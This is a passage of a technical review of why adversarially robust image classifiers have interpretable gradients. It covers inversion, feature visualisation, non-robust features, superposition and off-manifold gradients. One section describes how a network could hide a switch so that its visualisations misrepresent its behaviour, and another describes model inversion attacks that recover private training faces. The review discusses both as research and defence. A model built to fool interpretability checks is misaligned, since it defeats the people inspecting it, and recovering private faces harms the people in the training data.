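for several values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Averaging the pixels of two photographs gives a double exposure in which both are faintly visible. The interpolation through a robust representation gave plausible intermediate pictures instead. A standard network returned something close to the double exposure, which had served as the starting picture.

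### Visualising single units

To visualise a feature, Engstrom and colleagues changed an image in 200 steps of length 1 to raise a single entry of $R(x)$. Standard networks reached high activations, but the resulting images were mostly meaningless or still looked like the starting image. Adding small random shifts and rotations during optimisation, a common remedy, improved the images from VGG16, a standard network of another design, but they remained much harder to read than those from the robust network.

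In the robust network, optimising for a given unit produced the same kind of pattern from different starting pictures, including noise. Some patterns were specific enough to name, such as "stripes" or "red limbs". Each unit's pattern also appeared in the test photographs that activated it most strongly. The researchers could add stripes to a photograph and leave the rest mostly intact by stopping the optimisation as soon as the chosen unit's activation exceeded all others.

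The evidence for both inversion and visualisation is a large set of pictures, many made from randomly chosen photographs and units. Engstrom and colleagues did not test whether people could name what the reconstructions showed without seeing the originals, so there is no recognition rate. The unit names are also the researchers' own descriptions.

Their title describes robustness as a prior, which is accurate because someone still has to decide which changes the network should be stable under. Unlike a penalty added during inversion, this assumption enters during training and becomes part of the model. An inversion with no added penalty then depends only on the network and the starting picture. However, it describes the robust network, not a more accurate standard network trained on the same photographs.

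### A classifier as an image generator

The second paper, *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019), is by largely the same group and uses robust gradients to produce images for their own sake. According to *MAGIC* (2022), a later paper on image synthesis, it was the first to use a robust classifier in this way. It generates a picture of a class $y$ as follows.

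1. Compute the mean and covariance of the training pictures of class $y$, at reduced resolution.
2. Draw a random picture $x_0$ from the normal distribution with that mean and covariance. It looks like a blurry patch of colours.
3. Follow the robust classifier's gradient to lower the loss for label $y$, for 60 steps of length 1 on ImageNet.
4. After each step, project the picture back if it has moved more than 40 from $x_0$ in $\ell_2$ distance.

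The same descent on the loss serves several other tasks, with a different starting picture and a different way to preserve it.

| Task | Starting picture | What limits the change |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in a missing region | A photograph with a square patch set to its average colour | A penalty on changes outside the patch |
| Turning horses into zebras, or summer into winter | A photograph | An $\ell_2$ distance of 60 |
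| Sharpening a low-resolution picture | The picture, enlarged by repeating pixels | An $\ell_2$ distance of 8 or 15 |

They also turned hand-drawn sketches into realistic-looking animals, and painted features such as grass or sky onto chosen regions by raising single units.

Santurkar and colleagues reported two standard scores for the quality of generated images and compared them with those of BigGAN, the leading image generator at the time. The Inception Score is high when a separate ImageNet classifier confidently assigns each generated picture to one class and the classes vary across pictures. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of the same classifier's internal features on generated and real pictures, and lower is better.

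| Measure | Robust classifier | BigGAN | Real training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception Score, CIFAR-10 | 7.5 | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Inception Score, ImageNet | 259.0 | 233.1 | 331.9 |
| FID, ImageNet | 36.0 | 7.4 | – |

The Inception Score and FID disagree on ImageNet, and Santurkar and colleagues gave a convincing reason. The robust classifier's pictures are in effect adversarial examples, which often fool other networks as well. The Inception Score is higher when a network's predictions are confident, so it can rise because of changes that people would not see. BigGAN's training directly penalises pictures that a second network can tell from real ones, which favours a low FID. The ImageNet scores also come from slightly different resolutions. The results are therefore better evidence that the robust classifier produces strong class features than that it generates better pictures than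 BigGAN.

The measured gain in sharpening was tiny. On pictures reduced eightfold, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (a measure of pixel accuracy) was 21.53 decibels, compared with 21.30 for bicubic interpolation, an ordinary method of enlarging pictures.

The classifier used to generate the ImageNet pictures was right on only 45% of photographs, so a classifier does not need high accuracy to produce features of a class. But the pictures also depend on a prior in the random starting image, which already contains the typical colours and rough layout of the class. They are therefore weaker evidence about what a network computes than inversions that start from unstructured noise.

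A network trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness on horses and zebras did not produce plausible horses. The changes suggested that it associated "horse" with blue sky, so the gradient altered the background. If so, the images were still useful because they showed that the classifier relied on the wrong cue. Santurkar and colleagues did not confirm this by altering the sky in real photographs.

Others soon combined robust networks with separate generators. In *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021) trained a decoder to invert robust representations. They found that a simple decoder reconstructed images better from these than from a standard network's representations. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) used a robust classifier instead of an ordinary one to steer a diffusion model towards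 a class. These systems make better pictures, but some of the content again comes from the trained generator.

### Where the noise comes from

A linear example shows why the same optimisation leaves noise in one case and not in the other. Suppose we want to raise a unit's activation by 10, starting from a picture of random noise with 150,528 values. If the unit's input gradient has length 1, a change of length 10 is enough, which is about 0.026 per value, or 7 brightness steps. Noise drawn evenly between 0 and 1 typically varies by about 74 steps, so the result still looks like noise. If the gradient has length 0.05, the change must have length 200, or about 131 steps per value, and it will dominate the picture. Low sensitivity therefore forces a large change, but that change can still have a pattern that nobody recognises.

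Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how much of pixel space a network confidently assigns to each class. For a class $c$ and pictures with $D$ values, they study the set

$$\{ x \in [0,1]^D \; : \; p(c \mid x) > 0.9 \},$$

which they call the network's perceptual manifold for that class. For CIFAR-10, $D$ is 3,072. To sample from the set they start at random noise, follow the gradient of the log probability of the class, and stop as soon as the probability exceeds 0.9. This is feature visualisation of a class output with an early stop.

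They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy. Their main measure is the participation ratio. Let $\lambda_j$ be the variance of the samples along the $j$-th principal direction. Then

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big( \sum_j \lambda_j \big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

If the variance is equal in ten directions and zero in the rest, the ratio is 10. If one direction has a variance of 9 and nine others have a variance of 1, the ratio is $18^2 / 90 = 3.6$, because one direction dominates. A second estimate compares each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. When the dimension is high, the two distances are almost equal. The number of samples this estimate needs grows exponentially with the dimension, so for large sets it gives only a lower bound.

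Photographs of one CIFAR-10 class have a participation ratio of about 10. The corresponding set for a standard network has a ratio of about 3,060, almost the maximum. On ImageNet, the ratio is about 20 for photographs and more than 130,000 for a standard ResNet-50. CLIP's image encoder gives similar values. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the ratio falls as robust accuracy rises, but it is still about 250 for the most robust networks.

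The distance the optimiser moves the starting picture explains the noise more directly. Two random noise pictures of CIFAR-10 size are, on average, a squared distance of 512 apart. For the networks with the lowest participation ratios, the optimiser had to move a noise picture by a squared distance of about 600 before the network became confident, which meant replacing practically the whole picture. This distance falls towards zero as the ratio rises. A standard network becomes confident while the starting noise is almost unchanged.

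Salvatore and colleagues argue that dimension causes the short distances, and show it in a simplified model. If the set is an ellipsoid of $d$ dimensions at a random position, the directions outside it contribute on average

$$\frac{D - d}{6}$$

to the squared distance from a random picture. With $D = 3{,}072$ this is 510 for $d = 10$ and only 2 for $d = 3{,}060$. In real networks they found a correlation, which fits the model but does not prove that dimension is the cause.

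Strictly speaking, the set has all 3,072 dimensions for any network, robust or not, because a small enough change to a picture in it leaves the probability above 0.9. The participation ratio instead measures how widely the samples spread. The sampling procedure starts with noise in every direction, so if that noise remains, the ratio will be close to 3,072. The ratio and the distance are therefore not independent evidence, but both show that almost any noise image has a picture very near it that a standard network classifies confidently.

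The samples show that robustness often isn't enough to produce recognisable images. One network with a robust accuracy of 43% produced only noise, with participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016. A network with a robust accuracy of 60% produced recognisable dogs and horses, with ratios of about 300. The most robust network shown, at 71%, produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, with ratios from 80 to 140, but nothing recognisable for the other seven classes.

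This seems to contradict Aggarwal and colleagues, who obtained class features from much less robust networks, but differences in procedure probably explain the discrepancy. Aggarwal and colleagues started from photographs and allowed large changes, whereas Salvatore and colleagues started from noise at full contrast and stopped at the first confident prediction. The inversions by Engstrom and colleagues had to match 2,048 numbers over 10,000 steps, which is much stricter than raising one probability above 0.9. Whether the result is recognisable therefore depends on the starting image and the stopping rule as well as the network.

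### Can a visualisation show the wrong thing?

*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) questions the reliability of feature visualisation in general. The objection is that a network can be built or altered so that its visualisations show something unrelated to how it processes ordinary pictures. To see how this could happen, take a unit with activation

$$u(x) = s(x)\, a(x) + \big(1 - s(x)\big)\, b(x),$$

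where $a$ responds to dogs and $b$ to flowers. The switch $s$ is 1 for photographs and 0 for noise and for the half-finished images that an optimiser passes through. On every photograph, the unit is a dog detector. A visualisation that starts from noise follows the gradient of $b$ and produces a flower. The optimiser has worked correctly and the flower may be easy to recognise, but it says nothing about the unit's role in classification.

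Adversarial training does not rule this out. It constrains the network only within a small distance of the training images, such as 3, while the optimiser typically moves at least ten times as far and may start from noise. It also constrains the loss, and thus the final output, but not each internal unit. A network could meet both constraints and still contain a switch that operates beyond that distance.

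Robust networks do make it easier to check a visualisation against the unit's behaviour on photographs. Visualisations of standard networks are often unreadable, which leaves little to compare. In the example above, the photographs that activate the unit most strongly would show dogs, and the mismatch with the flower would reveal the switch. A visualisation that starts from a photograph might also reveal it, unless the switch flips close to the starting point. Engstrom and colleagues made both comparisons and found the same patterns in visualisations started from noise, in visualisations started from photographs, and in the test photographs that activated the units most strongly.

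Their agreement makes a hidden switch unlikely for the units shown. It is weaker evidence about moderate activations, because a unit that responds most to stripes may also respond somewhat to grass. Testing that would require adding and removing the pattern in ordinary pictures and measuring how the prediction changes.

### Features that reveal the training data

If a network's features are easy to turn back into pictures, someone may use them to recover private training data. In a model inversion attack, an attacker with access to a face classifier tries to reconstruct a recognisable image of a person whose photographs were in the training set. The attacker usually uses the classifier's gradients to search among the outputs of a face generator. A generator can produce a convincing face without the classifier, so researchers count an attack as successful only if a separate network identifies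 the result as the right person.

Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, compared 13 ways of training face-recognition classifiers, including several defences against model inversion attacks and two strengths of adversarial training. Under the usual attack settings, some networks appeared both robust and private. When Smith and colleagues adapted the attack to each network and used a robust network to identify the faces, leakage correlated much more closely with adversarial robustness. The study covers face recognition with two network designs, and the relation is statistical, so it does not show that every robust classifier leaks. It suggests that developers who train a robust network on private photographs should test for leakage with attacks adapted to that network.

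## First explanation: adversarial training removes features that people cannot see

Inversions of robust networks are recognisable even without an added prior, so the difference from standard networks must lie in what the two kinds of network have learned. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave an influential account of that difference. They mainly wanted to explain why adversarial examples exist, but their argument also explains readable gradients:

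1. Photographs contain patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so standard networks use these patterns.
2. People do not perceive them, so a gradient that depends on them looks like noise.
3. Adversarial training makes them useless, because the attack reverses them in the training pictures.
4. The network has to rely on the remaining patterns, which are closer to what people use.

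Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such patterns exist and what happens when they are gone. They did not test what people perceive.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions are for two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. A feature could measure how furry a picture looks, or how strongly its pixels match a faint chequerboard pattern.

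- A feature is useful if it correlates with the label: $\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \geq \rho$ for some $\rho > 0$.
- A useful feature is robust if it still does so after the worst allowed perturbation: $\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \, y f(x+\delta)\big] \geq \gamma$ for some $\gamma > 0$.
- A useful feature is non-robust if it fails this second condition for every $\gamma \geq 0$. On average, an attacker can make it point to the wrong class.

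Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out the second quantity for linear features. With an $\ell_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$ it equals

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] - \varepsilon \, \| \nabla_x f \|_2 ,$$

the feature's usefulness minus the budget times the length of its gradient.

The formula shows how non-robust features can dominate an input gradient. Suppose two features each have a correlation of 0.5 with the label, and the budget is 0.5. If the first has a gradient of length 0.2, its correlation falls to 0.4 under attack. If the second has a gradient of length 5, its correlation falls to −2. A classifier that adds the two with equal weight relies on them equally for ordinary pictures. But its input gradient is the sum of their gradients, in which the non-robust pattern is 25 times as strong as the robust one, so a person would see almost only the non-robust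 pattern. If adversarial training sets the non-robust feature's weight to zero, the robust pattern becomes visible.

Ilyas and colleagues proved a related result for two classes with normal distributions, means $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and a shared covariance $\Sigma$. The best standard classifier is linear, and its gradient points along $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Adversarial training finds the same mean but replaces the covariance with

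$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ gets smaller as the budget grows.

Suppose there are two measurements, with $\mu = (1, 0.2)$ and variances of 1 and 0.01. The second separates the classes better because its mean is two standard deviations from zero, while the first's is only one. But a change of 0.2 is enough to remove the second measurement's signal. The standard gradient is $(1, 20)$, which has a cosine of 0.24 with $\mu$. The cosine rises to 0.66 with $\lambda = 10$ and to 0.97 with $\lambda = 1$, so the gradient turns towards the line between the class averages.

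In more than two dimensions, the theorem guarantees better alignment only for the least favourable $\mu$. The line between the class averages also may not look meaningful, since the average cat photograph minus the average dog photograph is a blur.

### Two altered training sets

No one can list the features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues changed the training pictures. They first built a "robustified" version of CIFAR-10. For each training picture, they took another picture at random and adjusted it until its representation in an adversarially trained network closely matched the original's. They gave the new picture the original's label. Patterns that don't affect the robust network's representation should therefore come from the random starting picture, which is unrelated to the label. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network's representation.

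They then trained new networks in the ordinary way and tested them on the original test pictures.

| How the network was trained | Unaltered pictures | $\ell_2$ attack of 0.25 | $\ell_2$ attack of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, robustified pictures | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
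| Ordinary training, control pictures | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robustified pictures produced a considerably more robust network than ordinary training usually does, which supports the idea that adversarial examples arise partly from the data. But under the stronger attack, its accuracy was less than a third of the adversarially trained network's, so removing features this way reproduces only part of the effect of adversarial training.

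In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 picture by at most 0.5 in $\ell_2$ norm until a standard network assigned it to a chosen target class, then gave it that class's label. To a person, the new dataset looks completely mislabelled. In one version, they chose the target at random. In the other, they always used the next class in the list, so they labelled every deer "dog" and every dog "frog".

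Networks trained on these sets correctly classified 63.3% (random targets) and 43.7% (next class) of the original CIFAR-10 test pictures. The figures for Restricted ImageNet were 87.9% and 64.4%. The next-class results are more striking, because a network that had learned from the visible content of that set would call a real dog a frog and score close to zero. The network must have learned to recognise dogs from the tiny perturbations towards "dog" in the pictures of deer.

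Ilyas and colleagues also trained networks of five designs on a next-class set made with a standard ResNet-50. The better a design did on the original test pictures after this training, the more often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled normally trained networks of that design. This fits the idea that different networks learn similar non-robust features from the same data.

### What the perturbations contain

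In August 2019, the journal *Distill* published several comments on the paper, most of which included new experiments. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh tested whether the perturbations contained only non-robust features. A perturbation towards "dog" may also make the picture very slightly more dog-like, in ways that people could see if the change were larger. When the target labels are chosen at random, the picture's original content is unrelated to the label, so even these faint changes can help a network predict it.

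Goh trained a linear classifier using only ten provably robust linear features. When trained on the random-target set, it reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test pictures, well above the 10% expected by chance. When trained on the next-class set, it reached only 6.8%. Robust features therefore probably account for some of the 63.3% accuracy from the random-target set, but there is no sign that they contribute to the 43.7% from the next-class set. This makes the next-class experiment the better evidence for useful non-robust features.

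Wallace (2019) showed in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that networks can learn from wrongly labelled pictures that have not been perturbed. Wallace trained a network for only two passes through CIFAR-10, labelled the training pictures with its predictions and kept only the 18,768 mistakes. A new network trained only on these mistakes classified 49.7% of the test pictures correctly. The mistakes contain information about the first network. For example, if the first network labels a horse on green grass as a frog, the new network can learn to associate green with frogs, which is often correct. Wallace concluded that the relabelling experiment is a case of distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs.

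This description fits, but the perturbations must still contain useful patterns. In the next-class set, the labels depend only on the true class, so they contain no information about the first network's output for a particular picture. The information must be in the perturbation, and it helps on new photographs only if the same pattern occurs in them.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructed adversarial examples that contain no such information. Each PGD step pushed one network towards the target class while keeping ten others confident in the correct one. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 2.5, the resulting perturbations fooled the first network 99.3% of the time but a newly trained network only 1.7% of the time. Perturbations from ordinary PGD fooled the newly trained network 82.5% of the time.

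Nakkiran repeated the next-class experiment with both kinds of perturbation. A network trained on pictures with the ordinary perturbations gave the true class for 33.2% of the test pictures and the next class for 27.3%. A network trained on pictures with the new ones gave the true class for 2.8% and the next class for 70.8%, so it had learned the visible content and nothing useful from the perturbations. Even with ordinary PGD, the network does not always rely more on the invisible pattern than on the visible one. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, it gave the true class for 23.7% of the test pictures and the next class for 40.4%.

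A network can also lack robustness when the data contain no fragile features. Nakkiran generated pictures that were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple linear classifier can separate the two classes even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. Nakkiran then trained a ResNet-18 until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 such pictures, including those with wrong labels. An attacker could change its answer for almost every test picture by changing each pixel by 0.01. The weakness came from memorising the wrong labels, since a network trained for only one pass through the data was robust.

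Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted these results but replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They distinguished two possibilities. A network may be sensitive to a pattern that doesn't help classify real photographs, and better training could fix this. Or it may rely on a fragile pattern that does predict the label, so that removing the weakness means giving up useful information. Both occur, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the first kind "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one particular set of weights.

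Noise in a standard network's gradient can have two sources. Some of it may accurately reflect patterns the network relies on to make correct predictions, and the rest may reflect sensitivities that play no role on real photographs. The relabelling experiments do not measure how much comes from each. Adversarial training penalises both, so a clearer gradient after such training is not evidence that the noise it removed came from useful patterns.

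### Are they features at all?

The formal definition is too broad to settle this. Nakkiran objected that every dataset has non-robust features by this definition, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart with the same values on the data and different values only elsewhere. Goh also pointed out that mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one produces a feature that counts as useful and non-robust. With the earlier numbers, a robust feature might have a correlation of 0.5 with the label and a gradient of length 0.2, and an unrelated feature a correlation of zero and a gradient of length 5. Their equal mixture, rescaled to variance one, gets all its predictive value from the robust feature, but its correlation of 0.35 with the label falls to about −1.4 under attack.

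The next-class experiment rules out such mixtures as the whole explanation, as both Goh and Ilyas and colleagues noted. If they were, the attack would change only the useless part of each mixture, and the useful part would still indicate the original class. A network trained on those pictures would then link the useful part to the wrong label and do badly on the test set. The experiment therefore supports a stronger claim than the definition can express.

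*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) applies a stricter test to non-robust features. If they were as useful as the ordinary content of photographs, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone, not just correct labels. The paper concludes that they fail this test. They are therefore useful only in a narrower sense, since a pattern can help sort pictures into ten classes without describing their content well. This result does not refute the explanation of noisy gradients, which only requires that classifiers use such patterns.

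People may be able to detect some of these patterns when asked to think like a machine, even if they would never use them to name the object. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images. They guessed correctly well above chance for most of the images. This weakens the claim that people cannot see the patterns, but not the claim that they normally ignore them.

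### Why "robust" need not mean "human"

A robust feature is defined by a dataset, a label and a set of allowed perturbations, without reference to human perception. Many features that people would consider irrelevant therefore meet the definition. If most aeroplanes in a dataset appear against blue sky, the average background colour predicts "aeroplane". A perturbation of a few brightness steps can hardly change that average, so adversarial training does not remove the cue. Following the resulting gradient might add blue to the picture, which a viewer would readily understand, even though people would look for wings to recognise an aeroplane.

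Adversarial training can also remove features that people need, even when the attack budget is small. Suppose a hairline fracture in an X-ray is three brightness steps darker than the bone around it. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to eight steps can erase the fracture, or draw one on a healthy bone. Training against this attack strongly pushes the network to ignore such fractures, even though a radiologist would look for them.

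Robust features and human features overlap because people also ignore most changes of a few brightness steps, so training a network against such changes removes much of what people don't see. Robust embeddings also agree better with human similarity judgements, which is independent evidence for the overlap. But Gaziv and colleagues found that a larger perturbation budget does not always bring a network closer to human vision.

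Ilyas and colleagues accept much of this and conclude that interpretable models will require building human assumptions into training. They argue that as long as a network uses non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. Adversarial training avoids this conflict only by changing the network.

### Superposition: more features than dimensions

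Ilyas and colleagues describe which features a network uses, but not how it stores them. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause of adversarial examples in how features are stored. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often treat each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with 20 dimensions can hold only 20 directions at right angles to each other. But if most features are absent from most pictures, the network can store many more than 20 by letting their directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition.

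Overlapping features interfere with each other, so when one is active, the others appear slightly active too. Suppose a "dog" direction has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 99 other directions. Activating one of them at a strength of 0.05 adds only 0.005 to "dog", and the network can suppress such small errors with a threshold. An attacker who activates all 99 at this strength adds about 0.5. Small changes to many features add up in the same way as small changes to many pixels in a linear classifier.

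The account suggests why gradients look noisy. The gradient for "dog" contains the dog pattern plus a little of every pattern whose direction overlaps with it. A sum of many unrelated patterns looks like noise, even if each would be recognisable on its own. With less overlap, the dog pattern should stand out more clearly. Gorton and Lewis list the interpretability of robust networks among the facts that superposition could explain, but their experiments do not measure input gradients.

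They first tested the idea on a toy network that compresses 100 artificial features into 20 dimensions and tries to reconstruct them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the loss is the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. When the researchers made the features active less often, the network stored more of them and usually became easier to attack. When they trained it on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs, it stored fewer features. In one pair of networks they compared in detail, the average overlap was about twice as large in the standard network as in the robust one. Robust networks often resisted attacks better than other networks with the same total amount of superposition, and vulnerability dropped temporarily when features were stored in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, so the amount of superposition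 was not the only factor.

For real networks, Gorton and Lewis had only an indirect measure. They used sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions and approximate a layer's activations from a few of them at a time. They trained these autoencoders on ResNet-18 networks that had been trained on ImageNet with $\ell_2$ perturbation budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of active directions, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks better. PGD attacks also raised the average number of active directions in the last stage from 126 to 351.

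Gorton and Lewis interpret the lower error as a sign of less superposition and say that they know of no other explanation. One alternative is that the robust network represents fewer features. A layer of 512 dimensions can hold either 100 or 400 features at right angles, without any superposition. The layer with 100 is easier to rebuild from a short list of features because fewer are active at once. Gorton and Lewis also could not change superposition directly in a real network, so they could not test whether reducing it makes an image classifier robust.

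### Which features does the toy network drop?

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026), Elimadi connected the two accounts by proposing that adversarial training removes non-robust features, so the network has fewer features to store and needs less superposition. Elimadi used the same toy network, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, but decided in advance which features were robust, multiplying the values of 30 randomly chosen features by 6.0 and those of the other 70 by 0.2.

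The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested. A network with ordinary training dropped no features when each feature was inactive 88% or 90% of the time. The amplitudes chosen for the features largely explain the adversarially trained network's result. With 90% inactivity, an active strong feature has a value of about 5.7 and an active weak one about 0.19. The attack has a length of roughly 1, which is a tenth of the average input length. An attacker can therefore change a weak feature by about five times its active value, but a strong one by less than a fifth of its active value.

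The loss also favors dropping weak features. Because the error is squared, failing to reconstruct a strong feature adds about 900 times as much to the loss as failing to reconstruct a weak one. If adversarial training raises the penalty for storing features, the weak ones are the obvious ones to drop.

The toy network also reconstructs its input rather than classifying it. Its weak features are fragile but don't predict a label, so they are only a stand-in for the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues. Elimadi acknowledges that the construction is an approximation and that the amplitude ratio can affect the outcome. The result shows that the proposed chain can occur, but not that it occurs in image classifiers. Elimadi's next paper also cites evidence from Bereska and colleagues (2025) that adversarial training can enlarge a model's set of features, so robust networks may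 not always store fewer.

### Simpler representations and smaller circuits

Even if adversarial training simplifies what a network stores, it may not make the computation easier to trace. Elimadi tested this on GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (September 2026). Elimadi trained two copies of the model further on the same billion tokens (words or parts of words). One copy had ordinary training, and the other also trained on PGD perturbations of the vectors that represent the tokens.

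The main task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Both copies chose the right name more than 99% of the time, so a difference in accuracy cannot explain the results. The robust copy had simpler representations by two measures. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed its activations with 2.7% less error and had 1,196 features active at the relevant words, compared with 1,612 for the standard copy.

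Elimadi then looked for each copy's circuit, the smallest set of internal connections that reproduces the behaviour when the signals on all other connections come from a sentence with the names swapped. A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the original performance it recovers. Elimadi tested a fixed series of circuit sizes and recorded the first that reached each faithfulness target.

| Faithfulness required | Standard copy | Robust copy |
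|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 connections | 1,000 connections |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust copy needed more connections to recover 70% of the behaviour but far fewer to recover 95%, so simpler representations did not mean a smaller circuit at every level. The three other robust copies that passed Elimadi's checks also needed fewer connections at 90% and 95%, as did the robust copy in another pair trained on different text. The exact ratios are uncertain because the tested circuit sizes were far apart.

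This is encouraging for someone who wants a nearly complete account of a behaviour, because the standard copy's last few per cent depended on thousands of additional connections. But the test covers one well-matched task in a small language model, and the perturbations changed token vectors, not pixels, so it leaves open whether adversarial training also makes the circuits of image classifiers smaller.

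## Second explanation: robust gradients stay close to the set of realistic images

The first explanation concerns patterns that help a network predict labels. But Nakkiran's experiments showed that a network can also be sensitive to patterns that don't help it, and this makes its gradient noisy too. Srinivas and colleagues base their explanation on this useless sensitivity. Robust training, unlike ordinary training, gives a network a reason to ignore changes that lead off the data manifold, which is the set of realistic images. They argue that a robust network's gradient therefore lies mostly along the manifold, where small changes keep an image realistic.

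### Pictures with two pixels

Suppose that pictures have only two pixels and that the second is zero in every realistic picture. The data manifold is then the first axis. A linear model computes

$$f(x) = a\,x_1 + b\,x_2,$$

so its input gradient is $(a, b)$ for every picture.

A model with gradient $(1, 3)$ and one with gradient $(1, 0.1)$ give identical outputs on all realistic pictures, because $x_2$ is zero there. The first gradient has a squared length of 10, of which 9 comes from the second pixel, so its off-manifold share is 0.9. The second gradient's share is 0.01/1.01, or about 0.01. A display of the first gradient would mainly highlight a pixel that never varies in realistic pictures.

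The first model is also easier to attack. A picture with $x_1 = 1$ has a score of 1 in both models, and the nearest realistic picture with a score of zero is at distance 1. An attacker who can change both pixels can bring the score to zero with a change of length 0.32 in the first model, but needs a change of length 0.995 in the second. For a linear model and a flat manifold, the shortest attack is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times as long as the shortest realistic change, where $\rho$ is the off-manifold share.

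Ordinary training does not favour either model. Its loss depends only on $a$, so gradient descent leaves $b$ at its random starting value. Now add a gradient penalty. If the correct output is $x_1$ and the average of $x_1^2$ is 1, the objective with a squared error is

$$(1-a)^2 + \lambda\,(a^2 + b^2).$$

Its minimum is at $a = 1/(1+\lambda)$ and $b = 0$, because shrinking $b$ doesn't worsen the fit but shrinking $a$ does. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a step size of 0.1, gradient descent multiplies $b$ by 0.98 at each step, so $b$ falls from 3 to 0.1 in about 170 steps. Meanwhile, $a$ settles near 0.91. A much stronger penalty also shrinks $a$. With $\lambda = 10$, the best value of $a$ is 0.09, so the model hardly responds to the only pixel that matters.

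Adversarial training also affects $b$, because the attacker may change the second pixel even though it is the same in every real picture, and the damage the attacker can do grows with the length of the gradient.

### Two definitions and the theorem that links them

For real photographs, Srinivas and colleagues assume that the manifold has a tangent space at each picture $x$, the set of directions that run along the manifold there. Let $P_x$ be the projection onto this tangent space and $P_x^\perp = I - P_x$ the projection onto the directions perpendicular to it. The off-manifold part of any noise vector $u$ is then $u_{\text{off}} = P_x^\perp u$.

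A model with output $f$ has relative off-manifold robustness $\rho_1$ if

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}}) - f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u) - f(x))^2\big]} \leq \rho_1 .$$

The ratio compares how much the output changes under the off-manifold part of the noise with how much it changes under all of it. A model has on-manifold gradient alignment $\rho_2$ if

$$\frac{\| \nabla_x f(x) - P_x \nabla_x f(x) \|_2^2}{\| \nabla_x f(x) \|_2^2} \leq \rho_2 ,$$

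which is the off-manifold share from the two-pixel example. A small value means that the gradient lies almost entirely along the manifold.

The theorem states that the two ratios are equal for Gaussian noise as its standard deviation $\sigma$ goes to zero. The proof takes four steps.

1. For small noise, a first-order Taylor expansion gives $f(x+u) - f(x) \approx u \cdot \nabla_x f(x)$.
2. The components of $u$ are independent and have variance $\sigma^2$, so the average of the squared change is $\sigma^2 \|\nabla_x f(x)\|_2^2$.
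3. The off-manifold part of the noise has the covariance $\sigma^2 P_x^\perp$. Its average squared effect is therefore $\sigma^2 \|P_x^\perp \nabla_x f(x)\|_2^2$.
4. In the ratio of the two averages $\sigma^2$ cancels, and what remains is the off-manifold share of the gradient.

The result is exact for noise of any size in the linear two-pixel model. It needs further assumptions when the manifold is curved and the noise is larger, because a large step in a direction that leads off the manifold may land on another part of it.

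The theorem holds for any differentiable function, whether or not it was trained to be robust. Given the theorem, we can explain why robust gradients look realistic by explaining why robust networks are less sensitive to unrealistic changes than to realistic ones. The reason is not obvious, because adversarial attacks and gradient penalties treat all directions in pixel space alike.

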